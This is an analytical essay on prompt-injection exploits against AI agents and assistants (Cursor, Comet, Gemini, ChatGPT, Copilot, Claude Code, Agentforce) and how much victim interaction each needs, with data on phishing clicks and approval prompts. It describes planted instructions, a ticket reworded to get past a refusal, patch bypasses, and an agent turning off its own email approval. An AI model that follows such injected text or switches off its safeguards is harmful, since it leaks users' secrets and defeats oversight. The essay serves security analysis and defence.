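A document is harder to refuse when your job is to handle it. On 1 August 2025, Zenity Labs published another AgentFlayer attack against Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Developers can connect Cursor to Jira, a work-tracking system, and ask the agent to help with their tickets. Many companies automatically copy customers' support emails into Jira, so an outsider can create a ticket by sending an email.

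The attack began when a developer asked Cursor for help with a malicious Jira ticket. The researcher first wrote an open request for API keys in the ticket, and Cursor refused it. After the researcher reworded the ticket, Cursor found a secret in the company's code and sent it out. Zenity Labs calls this a "0click attack through a malicious Jira ticket", although the developer had to start the task.

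An attacker can also make this request more likely. Chang and colleagues discuss a similar attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems with it. They explain that the attacker wrote a public report of what looked like a genuine problem, which led the user to ask the agent to deal with it. EchoLeak's attacker, by contrast, had to guess what the employee would ask.

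The Jira attack also depended on a setting called auto-run, which lets Cursor act without asking for approval. Zenity Labs describes the setting as common, because "approving every tool call is exhausting", but gives no figures. In a second test, aimed at login details stored elsewhere on the developer's computer, the researcher had turned auto-run off as a precaution. Cursor found the dummy login details and was ready to send them to an outside address, but did not send them. Zenity Labs states that Cursor would have sent them automatically with auto-run on. This is very plausible given the first test, but the attack in the second test still needed approval.

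Cursor's developers replied that this was a known issue. They advise users to review each connection before installing it and to use only those that access trusted content. A company that follows this advice strictly would have to disconnect Jira or stop copying customers' emails into it.

### Asking a browser to accept an invitation

An agentic browser can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms on the user's behalf. In March 2026, Zenity (2026) disclosed PleaseFix, a family of attacks on such browsers. The first detailed case targeted Perplexity's browser, Comet. The attacker sent a job interview invitation with instructions planted far below the visible text. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the browser followed the instructions to an outside website, then opened a file of passwords on the user's computer and sent the contents to the attacker.

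Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* states that "The attack is zero-click" and, two sentences later, that the rest follows "Once the user asks Comet to accept the meeting". If the user had set off the attack by clicking an Accept button, everybody would have called it one-click. Here the user asks the browser to accept instead. Either way, the user decides whether to accept the meeting, and could refuse because the sender is a stranger. Ravia's team had treated a similar decision in EchoLeak, about a SharePoint invitation, as an obstacle to remove.

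Accepting the meeting may not have been the only request that worked. Zenity Labs set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and kept revising the invitation while trying different requests. It claims that an attacker can repeat this until the attack works "across a wide range of benign user prompts", and then needs only one attempt against the real target. This is an important advantage for attackers, since the target doesn't see the failed attempts. But Zenity Labs doesn't list the requests or give their success rates, and all of them presumably had to involve the invitation.

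Perplexity classified the flaw as critical and blocked its agent from opening local files. Zenity Labs found a way around the first patch, and confirmed in February 2026 that a second patch stopped the attack. In August it presented a much wider set of PleaseFix attacks, some of which got past Perplexity's block again. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes six groups of attacks on five browsers and claims that all of them need "zero human intervention". Its own descriptions of how they start are more varied:

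| Group of attacks | What starts the attack | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-Site Scripting | The user asks Claude in Chrome to summarise the inbox | Leaked Gmail messages, shared the user's Google Drive and took over several accounts |
| PerplexedBrowser | The user asks Comet to accept an invitation | Leaked local files and took over a password manager |
| Breaking the Patch | The same invitation, by a different route to the files | Reached local files despite Perplexity's block |
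| GrandTheftAtlas | OpenAI's browser, Atlas, follows a link under a popular social media post | Sent phishing messages and, in another attack, ordered goods for the attacker |
| Agent127 | Zenity's summary names no particular request | Reached private services on the user's computer, in two cases giving the attacker full control of it |
| HistoryFixing | The user or the agent clicks once, and the agent later reads the browser history | Deleted servers, leaked the browsing history and exposed private code |

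The inbox summary is the easiest of these requests for an attacker to wait for, and the user never has to choose the attacker's email. The link on social media is harder to judge because an agent might follow it while browsing for some other purpose, or the user might direct the agent to it. In HistoryFixing, the user may have to click. Zenity later summarised the demonstrations as working "all without a single click from the user", which could be consistent with this if the agent did the clicking each time. The summary does not describe, for any of the groups, an agent that starts by itself when the attacker's text arrives.

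### DuneSlide and the "benign prompt"

Ravia's research group at Aim Security later became part of Cato. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws the group found in Cursor. By then, Cursor ran commands without asking for approval before each one, in a sandbox meant to stop them from changing the rest of the computer. The flaws let injected instructions write files outside the sandbox and then take control of the computer.

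Ravia claims, in almost the same words as for EchoLeak, that the attack needs no "specific user interaction", and explains in the next sentence that it starts when the victim makes an innocuous request that brings in the attacker's text, for example through a web search or a connected service. The developer must ask for something that leads Cursor to the attacker's page, but doesn't have to choose that page, unlike the user who chooses a document to upload. Ravia gives no example of such a request and no estimate of how often a search would return a poisoned page.

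The official records of the two flaws mention this request, but the severity scores don't count it as user interaction. NIST's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* describes an attack with "no user interaction beyond a benign prompt". GitHub, which supplied the score, set User Interaction to None under CVSS version 4.0 and gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) uses the same phrase for the other flaw, with User Interaction set to None under version 3.1 and a score of 9.8.

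On a plain reading of CVSS 3.1, a benign prompt is a user action, so User Interaction should be Required. That change lowers the score from 9.8 (Critical) to 8.8 (High). An assessor could defend None by arguing that the flaw is in the sandbox. In the records, a "malicious agent" escapes the sandbox, and if the agent is the attacker, the user's prompt comes before the attack begins. This is a reasonable way to score a sandbox, but a company can't use the resulting score to judge how much an outside attacker needs from its developers.

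Cursor initially rejected the report, saying that misuse of connected services was outside its threat model. It reopened the case after the researchers went to its security team, and fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released in April 2026.

### Instructions that wait for a reply

In the attacks so far, one request was enough to start the agent on the attacker's task. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated attacks on Google's Gemini assistants that often needed two messages from the user. In one, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the context. Gemini listed the events, the user replied "thanks", and Gemini opened the windows in the user's apartment.

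The delay has to do with how Gemini divided its work. A main model planned each task and called smaller agents for the calendar, home devices and other tasks. The calendar agent could not start the home agent directly, but its output went back to the main model. The planted instructions therefore stayed in the conversation until the user's next message, when the main model could act on them. Brodt and colleagues explain that attackers adopted this kind of delay to get past designs that prevent an agent from changing its plan after it reads untrusted material.

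For the home devices, the triggers were a few polite replies such as "thanks", "sure" and "great". Almost any English word would have triggered another demonstration, which deleted a random calendar event. Other versions started a video call that showed the user to the attacker, or sent the titles of the user's meetings to an outside website.

These replies are easy to predict, and no user could reasonably see "thanks" as risky, but they are not certain to happen. A user who asks about the day's meetings, reads the answer and closes the app has exposed Gemini to the instructions without triggering them. The paper has no data on how often people thank Gemini, so it is hard to know how much requiring a second message reduces the attacker's chances. The version that accepted almost any word would miss only the users who sent no further message.

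Nassi and colleagues discuss the label more openly than most of the companies. They accept that the attack could be called one-click, because the victim has to act, but they consider it effectively zero-click, since the average person checks meetings or email several times a day. They settle on "1/2-click". However, most people can check their calendar by looking at it, and opening the calendar app doesn't expose Gemini to anything. Their argument therefore depends on how often people ask Gemini about their calendar, which the paper doesn't estimate.

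Delivery could also involve the victim. Users can set Google Calendar to automatically show invitations from everyone, only those from known senders, or only those they have responded to by email. With the last setting, the victim would have to respond to the attacker's invitation before Gemini could find it. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to have kept the default, and note that a boss, spouse or former friend may already be a known sender. Both points are plausible, though the first is an assumption.

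### How the Gemini study scores user interaction

The paper's risk assessment, which the team adapted from a car security standard, includes a user interaction score from 0 to 3. An attack gets 3 if it needs no interaction, 2 if it needs a common one (such as asking about upcoming meetings), 1 if it needs a less common one (such as asking for recent Google Docs) and 0 if it needs heavy interaction, such as the user supplying information. Every threat in the study gets 2 except phishing, which gets 0 because the victim has to enter personal details on a fake website.

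This scale measures how common the necessary request is, which CVSS leaves out. It would score a question about today's meetings differently from one about an obscure document, even if both are equally innocent. ShadowLeak might well get a 1, since Deep Research is a special mode that takes up to half an hour, while the first ZombieAgent attack would probably get a 2.

But the scale doesn't count how many messages the attack needs. According to the study, Gemini produced an abusive answer as soon as the user asked about meetings, but opened the windows only after the user had also thanked it. Both attacks get a 2. If half of users closed the app without replying, the second attack would work half as often, but its score would not change.

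User interaction also has little influence on the final result. The team estimates how likely an attack is by averaging the user interaction score with five others, such as those for the equipment and expertise an attacker needs. Phishing loses two points on user interaction, but this lowers its average by only a third of a point, and the team still rates it "likely", compared with "very likely" for the others. The finding that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk therefore depends much more on the attacks needing little equipment or expertise than on what victims do.

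Nassi's team told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google responded with several defences, including more confirmations for sensitive actions. In the paper, the team separately reassesses the risk with a set of recommended defences in place and lowers the likelihood to "unlikely". The user interaction score stays at 2, even though some of the recommended defences would ask the user to confirm an action. An attack that needed that confirmation would require more from its victim than a frequent request.

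### Replies that the attacker arranges

An attacker can make the trigger rarer as well as more common. In one case that Chang and colleagues examine, a spreadsheet contained an instruction that applied only when the user asked about a customer named Johann. Anyone could open the file and ask about other customers without harm. This condition makes the attack less likely to run, but it may help an attacker who wants to affect one kind of task and otherwise go unnoticed.

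In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the attacker made the assistant ask for the reply that the attack needed. The instructions were in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot provided one and then asked whether the information had been helpful. According to Chang and colleagues, either a positive or a negative answer caused Copilot to save a malicious instruction in its memory.

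Asking a question makes a reply more likely than waiting for "thanks" does. Answering the question also differs from approving an action. A user who sees a request to send an email can refuse it by saying no, but a user who told Copilot that the summary was unhelpful would still have completed the planting. The user could have avoided it by ignoring the question or changing the subject, but had no reason to do either. The answer is literally an interaction, but it gave the user no control over what happened.

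### One act, many later sessions

Once Copilot had saved the instruction, the user no longer needed to open the Einstein document. The instruction persisted across conversations and influenced later answers that contained the user's secrets. This complicates counting the victim's acts, because the act that exposes the assistant to the attacker's document can come weeks before the act that leads to harm.

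In ZombieAgent's third type of attack, the user shared a malicious file with ChatGPT once, and ChatGPT saved two rules in its memory, which is on by default. One rule made it open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and follow the instructions in that email before answering. The other made it save any sensitive information the user shared. Radware notes that the rules still applied in new chats.

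Suppose a user shares the file and then sends ChatGPT 200 messages over the next month. An attack without memory has one chance to work, when ChatGPT reads the file. ZombieAgent could have up to 200 more, whatever the messages were about. In the first type of ZombieAgent attack, a request for help with a poem would have been harmless because it had nothing to do with Gmail, but once the rules were in memory, the same request would have caused ChatGPT to open the attacker's email.

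The chain as a whole needed the user to give ChatGPT the attacker's file, although each later leak needed only a routine request, or even nothing beyond normal use of ChatGPT. A researcher who looked only at the later sessions might describe the whole attack that way. The handover shouldn't count as setup, because it exposed the model to the attacker's text and the attack could not have happened without it. It makes sense to classify the whole chain by the handover and to state separately that the user had to do it only once.

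The two memory attacks differ in whether the assistant has to return to the attacker's content. In the Copilot case, the harmful instruction was stored in memory. ZombieAgent's first rule made ChatGPT fetch an email, so deleting that email would probably have left the rule with nothing to carry out, at least until the attacker sent another with the same subject. The user had no further contact with the attacker's content in either case.

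Fetching instructions from outside also lets the attacker change them. An October 2024 attack on ChatGPT, one of 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues reviewed, used saved memories to make ChatGPT repeatedly collect new commands from GitHub. After planting the memories, the attacker could choose a new goal without another mistake by the victim.

Stored instructions also change when caution could help. The user's best chance to avoid ZombieAgent's third attack was before sharing the file. After that, neither being careful with new files nor deleting the original would have removed the rules. Someone would have had to look through ChatGPT's saved memories and recognise that two of them did not belong there.

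Products without a memory feature can have the same problem if they keep records that an agent later trusts. In HistoryFixing, one click planted false entries in the browser's history, and the agent later read them as facts about the user. Zenity reports that the entries stay until someone clears the history by hand.

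## How much protection does a required click or approval give?

Some exploits need the victim to follow a link, open a web page or approve an agent's action. Their discoverers usually call them one-click, and most fall outside even the looser meaning of zero-click. The required click or approval protects people only if they refuse it, and studies of phishing and of coding agents give some idea of how often they do.

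### Links that submit a prompt

In some products, clicking a link could open the assistant, fill in a prompt and submit it. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a January 2026 attack that used this feature in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own Copilot site, and Copilot followed the instructions in the link as if the victim had written them. It then fetched more instructions from the attacker's server, which could choose each one based on the previous answer. The server could request the victim's location, then any information Copilot had about the victim, then a summary of the latest conversation, and the leak continued even if the victim closed the tab.

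Varonis stresses that Reprompt, unlike EchoLeak, requires no prompt from the user. In that respect, the "one-click" attack needed less from its victim than the "zero-click" one. EchoLeak's attacker had to wait for the employee to ask a suitable question, but the employee never had to interact with anything the attacker sent. Reprompt required one click from the victim and began immediately afterward.

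Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. After the employee clicked, Copilot searched their mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image. The browser requested the image while Copilot was still writing, before the software had made the answer safe to display. Subject lines often contain login codes, so a stolen one could help an attacker get into other accounts. The employee might notice Copilot "thinking" and then an odd reply, but by then the browser had already sent the data.

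Checking where the link led before clicking, as people are often told to do, would have shown a real Microsoft site. Varonis says anti-phishing tools don't block such links for the same reason. It advises users to be wary of links to Microsoft services with long, encoded endings, but many legitimate links also have them, so the advice is little help in spotting a malicious one.

Microsoft patched the flaw and marked it critical, but its severity scores were lower. The Hacker News (2026), in *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, reports a CVSS score of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The User Interaction field could explain the difference. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that lets any outsider easily read confidential data over the network, and do nothing else, scores 7.5 if User Interaction is None and 6.5 if it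 is Required. This explanation is only a guess, because other combinations of values give the same scores. None would also be hard to justify for an attack that starts with a click.

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, had a similar weakness. Luz (2026) explains in *PromptFiction* that clicking a specially made link opened the app and immediately submitted a prompt, so the user had no time to read it and didn't need to press send. The visible part of the prompt could be a harmless request for help with a trip, with the attacker's instructions out of sight below it. Claude could leak the user's past conversations on an ordinary installation, and could even run the attacker's code on a computer set up for coding.

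Anthropic's fix makes the prompt wait until the user presses send. The attack now needs two actions, and the user has a chance to read the text before the second. It is unclear how many users would read it. In an earlier attack, Luz's company, Oasis Security, used a link to load a hidden prompt into a Claude chat, and the victim only had to press send. If the rest of the text is still hidden, a user who sees an innocent-looking request for help with a trip may well press send.

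AgentForger, an exploit unrelated to AgentFlayer that Zenity disclosed in July 2026, used one click to give an attacker ongoing access to a victim's accounts. It targeted the tool that ChatGPT's business customers use to build agents. The user normally decides what an agent should do, which accounts it may use, which actions need approval and whether to put it into service. Zenity Labs found that an attacker could make all these decisions for the user through a link to ChatGPT. After the click, the builder created an agent, connected it to email and chat accounts that the victim had already linked to ChatGPT, and changed the approval setting for Outlook to "Never ask". It then ran the agent and scheduled it to check the inbox every five minutes for the attacker's instructions and email back the results.

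Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) reports that the whole process ran "without a single confirmation". ChatGPT had an approval step for sending email, but the attacker's text could switch it off. An approval step gives little protection if the agent can switch it off when told to. After the first click, the agent received every further order in an unattended run, with no action by the victim.

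The victim had to be logged in, have access to the agent builder and have at least one linked account. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* points out that the attacker also had to phish the employee successfully. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity Labs reported it.

In all four attacks, the attacker's text took the place of the user's own message. A filter can treat an instruction in an email as suspicious because emails aren't supposed to give the assistant orders, but user messages are. The click therefore probably made the model more likely to comply, in addition to exposing it to the text. It didn't guarantee compliance, since Copilot's safeguards blocked Varonis' first attempts to get data out.

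### Does visiting a page count as a click?

ShadowPrompt also passed off the attacker's text as the user's, but it was widely described as needing no clicks. It targeted Claude's Chrome extension, which has over three million users and can read pages and act on websites for them. Koi Security, which found the attack, reports that the extension accepted prompts from any site within Anthropic's claude.ai domain. One of those sites ran another company's CAPTCHA software (puzzles that check whether a visitor is human), and an old version had a flaw. A malicious page could load that version invisibly and use the flaw to send Claude a prompt. Claude could then send emails in the victim's name or hand over access to their Gmail. Anthropic fixed the extension in January 2026, and the CAPTCHA company fixed its software in February.

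Koi Security described the victim's role as "No clicks, no permission prompts. Just visit a page". The Hacker News (2026) reported that a user could trigger the attack "simply by visiting a web page". SOCRadar, another security company, called it zero-click because Claude could act on the attacker's prompt when someone visited the page, even if they clicked nothing.

This argument has some merit, because the page shows the victim nothing to accept or refuse, and people open web pages all day. If the attacker broke into a site the victim already used, the victim would never see a suspicious link.

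However, nothing happens until the victim opens the page, and people usually reach an unfamiliar page by clicking a link. NSO's early phone exploits worked the same way, and Beer and Groß call them one-click. Varonis likewise calls Reprompt one-click, counting the click that takes the victim to the page. The attack starts when that page loads.

ShadowPrompt is not strictly zero-click on any reading, because the victim has to visit a web page. Under CVSS 4.0, the visit would probably count as Passive interaction, like FIRST's example of a modified website. Whether caution helps depends on how the attacker brings people to the page. The victim can ignore a link in an email, but can't be expected to avoid a familiar site that someone has secretly altered.

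### How many people click?

Companies often send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, so there is plenty of data on how often people click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed 192,840 such emails, sent to 19,341 employees in 17 campaigns. The employees clicked on 12.47% of them.

Requiring a click protects a single recipient of a single email, because the attack would fail about seven times in eight, but it protects an organisation much less. If each recipient independently has a 12.47% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is 74% for an email sent to 10 people and 93% for one sent to 20. An email to 1,000 people would get about 125 clicks. Even if only one recipient in ten met the conditions for AgentForger, the attacker would end up with about 12 agents inside the company.

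These estimates are a little too high for small groups because the recipients all see the same email, which may be clumsy enough to fool nobody or good enough to fool half the office. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which reports on more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails sent during 2024, gives different failure rates for different templates. The larger data set ends in February 2020 and comes from an employer where a fifth of the employees were faculty, so the rate at a bank today could be quite different.

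Some people also click much more than others. Of the employees who clicked in one campaign, 20.04% clicked again in the next, even though they had immediately seen a page explaining their mistake. Among those who hadn't clicked, 9.25% clicked in the next campaign, so people who resist one email are still at risk from later ones. An attacker who can send many different emails will tend to find the people who click most.

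A click also leads to harm more directly in these exploits than in much ordinary phishing. Someone who clicks a typical phishing link still has to type a password into a fake page, and may notice something wrong before doing so. SearchLeak and AgentForger required no second step, so the user had no such chance after clicking. Employees in the phishing study sometimes reported a message after clicking its link. In a one-click attack, such a report could warn colleagues but would come too late to protect the person who clicked.

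Links to ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 may draw clicks more often than the links in these tests, because their genuine addresses make them look safer and employees may be used to receiving them. None of the companies that disclosed the attacks reports testing this by sending the links to real employees.

### What an approval is supposed to do

An approval usually comes later in an exploit chain than a click, and coding agents ask for approval especially often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asks the user before running a command or modifying a file. Users who tire of these permission prompts can allow a whole type of action in advance, confine the agent to a sandbox, or turn on a bypass mode that removes the prompts. In auto mode, which Anthropic added later, another model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous.

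A folder-trust dialog appears earlier, when a developer first opens a project with the agent. The developer chooses whether to trust the project as a whole, so one answer can cover many things they haven't seen.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, shows how much access a single approval can give. Many coding agents can use MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools, and a project can include its own. Adversa AI built a malicious project whose settings approved the attacker's server in advance. A developer who downloaded the project and opened it in Claude Code saw the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The answer "Yes, I trust this folder" was already selected, so pressing Enter was enough to start the server. The server could then read anything the developer could, including saved passwords and the code of other projects.

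TrustFall isn't really prompt injection, because the model does not have to read or obey anything. The server starts before the model does any work, so the developer's acceptance is the only obstacle between opening the project and the harm. (In automated build pipelines, where nobody is there to answer, Claude Code skips the question entirely.)

Adversa AI tried the attack on three other command-line coding agents, and it worked on all of them. They differed in what they told the developer:

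| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Answer selected at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Datadog Security Labs later found a related gap in OpenAI's Codex. Even after users have trusted a project, Codex prompts them to review certain commands that the project is set up to run automatically. It did not prompt them for a second review before starting the project's MCP servers.

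### Did the developer consent?

Anthropic reviewed TrustFall and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. In its view, a developer who accepts the folder consents to the project's full configuration, including any servers it defines. In 2025 Anthropic had fixed a flaw that let servers start before the dialog appeared, because the developer hadn't yet agreed to anything.

Adversa AI doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the line, but objects that the developer can't give informed consent because the dialog doesn't describe what will happen. The dialog does mention that Claude will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but the server is a separate program that doesn't need Claude to run it and isn't limited to the files "here". Before version 2.1, Claude Code showed a warning that the project's servers could execute code, and let the developer trust the folder without enabling the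 servers. Anthropic removed both the warning and the option.

Adversa AI also finds Anthropic's treatment of risky settings inconsistent. If a project tries to turn on bypass mode, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" already selected. A project that starts its own server gets no such warning, although the server can do at least as much damage. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the system, and that the extra warning on one doesn't imply a missing safeguard on the other.

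Anthropic's position is reasonable if a developer who trusts a project was going to run its code anyway. But many developers may open an unfamiliar project in a coding agent to find out what it does, so they have to decide whether to trust it before they know enough to judge. Adversa AI seems right that the dialog should at least include a notice that programs will start, as Gemini CLI's does.

A better dialog would still give limited protection. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that Gemini CLI's list gives a careful reader something to inspect. But the attacker chooses the names on that list and can give a malicious server a name that suggests an ordinary development tool. To detect this, the developer would have to look at what the server does, which takes far longer than pressing Enter.

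The disagreement doesn't change how we count the victim's acts. Accepting the folder is a deliberate act, and CVSS 4.0 would class it as Active. But a deliberate act can give almost no protection. In this case, a developer who read all of Claude Code's dialog would still not have learned that a server was about to start.

Permission prompts for single actions can have the same problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who approved an action, only for the agent to do something the participant didn't expect. Adversa AI mentions a later attack in which part of the command didn't fit in the visible part of the approval box. Approval protects users only to the extent that the description they see is accurate and complete, and an attacker may be able to influence that description.

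### What people say they do with permission prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Among those 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

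A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. But 76.6% said they check more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, they might notice an attacker's request, because it often has nothing to do with the task.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Reviewing the code is not enough, because a command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the finished code.

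The developers were most careful about requests to read secrets and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about requests to use the internet, outside services or connected tools, which 36% often approved that way. In most of the data thefts described so far, the data left through this kind of action.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Among developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Those who delegate the most may also hear the most about problems, so the gap does not show that awareness makes people careless. Still, it is a bad sign for companies that hope to solve the problem with training. Developers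 who looked at the exact changes an agent had made to their files were more careful about several dangerous kinds of request, perhaps because they were used to checking something concrete.

Another approach is to let people write rules in advance, when they aren't in a hurry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, in which the agent sometimes went beyond what the user had asked. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked fewer of these excessive actions than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants mostly wrote rules that told the agent to ask, so they still had to decide later at an ordinary approval prompt, and they explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

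### What does a 97% approval rate show?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts in real use, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode. Anthropic says a rate this high suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively", but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The rate alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 requests are dangerous. A perfectly careful user who rejected only those would approve 99.9%, and a user who never read anything would approve 100%. A rate of 97% is lower than both, so some of the rejected requests were presumably harmless actions that the user didn't want.

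Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they can push back. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder, which almost never deserves a rejection. Users may reject a plan because it adds a feature in the wrong way or because they would prefer a different design.

The protection an approval prompt gives depends on how often people reject dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

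Users of Claude Code reject 3% of requests overall. If the testers had not been reading the requests, we would expect them to have rejected the dangerous command about that often, so their 13.6% rejection rate suggests that some of them were reading. By the end of a long session, the rate was 5%, close to what we would expect from people who had stopped reading. This comparison is rough because the testers and the ordinary users were different people doing different work.

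The testers may have behaved differently from developers at their own computers. They had nothing of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to stop asking users by default. Still, the command in the test was obviously dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to disguise it. People in the simulated workday also approved most of what they should have stopped, which gives the result some independent support.

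Approval prompts are mostly harmless, which is probably much of the reason people pay little attention to them. Someone who has approved 50 safe requests in a row has learned that reading them is a waste of time. Asking for approval more often may therefore reduce the protection each approval gives.

In these two studies, users approved about 86% of dangerous commands but clicked on about 12% of phishing emails. The difference is surprising because CVSS 4.0 treats an approval as a more demanding form of interaction than a visit to a modified website. The settings are very different, but one plausible reason for the gap is that a phishing email comes from outside and interrupts the victim's work, whereas a permission prompt comes from the victim's own tool and rejecting it interrupts the work.

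### When nobody has to approve

An exploit described as requiring approval may run without it for many users, because they have already turned off approval prompts or allowed commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. It also found that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Almost half of command-line users had written rules allowing some shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly any command.

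In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the humans blocked 13.6%. But in Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user had authorised. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for risky changes to important systems.

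Results against prompt injection depend heavily on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% in bypass mode, so auto mode had very little left to stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a better idea of what automatic review can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer, which means that the reviewer removed about seven in ten successes. (OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.)

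Automatic review also makes the number of human acts a poor guide to risk. An exploit that once needed a developer to approve a command may now need only a routine request, so it could qualify as workflow zero-click. But the attacker now has to get past a model that doesn't tire, which is considerably harder, on Anthropic's figures, than getting past a tired developer. The zero-click label would still make the exploit seem more dangerous than before.

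## Which exploits run with no human act at all?

An exploit can be strict zero-click only if the agent starts by itself, and even then a person may have to approve, click or open something before the harm occurs. It can be hard to tell which exploits qualify because researchers and journalists tend to describe the attacker's message in detail but say very little about what started the agent.

### An agent that answers its own mail

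The AgentFlayer attack on Copilot Studio is the clearest case. An incoming email started the agent, and nobody had to approve its reply.

This also gave the attacker an easy way to prepare. The agent replied to Zenity Labs' first email with the names of its knowledge sources, and to a second with a list of its tools. The researchers used these names to write precise instructions. One email made the agent send back the whole file of account representatives, and another made it fetch customer records from Salesforce and send dozens of them in a single message. The replica's file had only about ten rows, but Zenity Labs estimates that the agent could leak about 100 at a time.

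The attacker could learn from the real target because it answered within seconds. EchoLeak's attacker could not do this, because if no data arrived, they would not have known whether the employee had yet to ask Copilot a suitable question or Copilot had read the email and ignored it.

A Copilot Studio agent starts on incoming mail only if its builder sets it up that way, but this customer-service agent could hardly have done its job without that trigger. The builder can also restrict which addresses set the agent off. Zenity Labs advises naming the exact addresses, which doesn't suit a customer-service inbox because it has to accept mail from unknown senders.

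Zenity Labs says that McKinsey also let any email trigger its agent, but Zenity attacked only the replica. The test shows that the design was exploitable on Microsoft's platform at the time, but not that McKinsey's own agent would have leaked anything, since it may have had other protections.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2025, two months after Zenity Labs reported it. Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier for injected instructions. Emails from strangers could still start an agent, so an attacker who reworded an instruction to get past the classifier would still not have needed anyone else to act. Zenity Labs expects attackers to keep finding such wordings.

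### Is submitting a public form enough?

Companies put Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form on their websites to collect inquiries from potential customers. Each submission becomes a record, called a lead, in the company's customer database. Anyone can fill in the form, so an attacker can get text into the database without an account or a stolen password. In most of the published attacks, whether an agent then reads that text depends on an employee.

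ForcedLeak, which Noma Security reported to Salesforce in July 2025, affected any organisation that used Web-to-Lead with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker put instructions in the description field of the Web-to-Lead form. According to SecurityWeek, the injection triggered when an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, lists the employee's request as a separate step, "Realistic employee interaction", between the attacker's submission and the injection. Agentforce then carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's, and an image request sent the data out.

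ForcedLeak is therefore workflow zero-click. The attacker could be fairly confident that someone would look at the lead, because companies collect leads to follow them up. But the employee might read it without Agentforce or delete it as spam.

Noma also found that Salesforce had let one of its trusted domains expire. An attacker could have registered the domain and received the stolen data there, which would have made the theft harder to notice. Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

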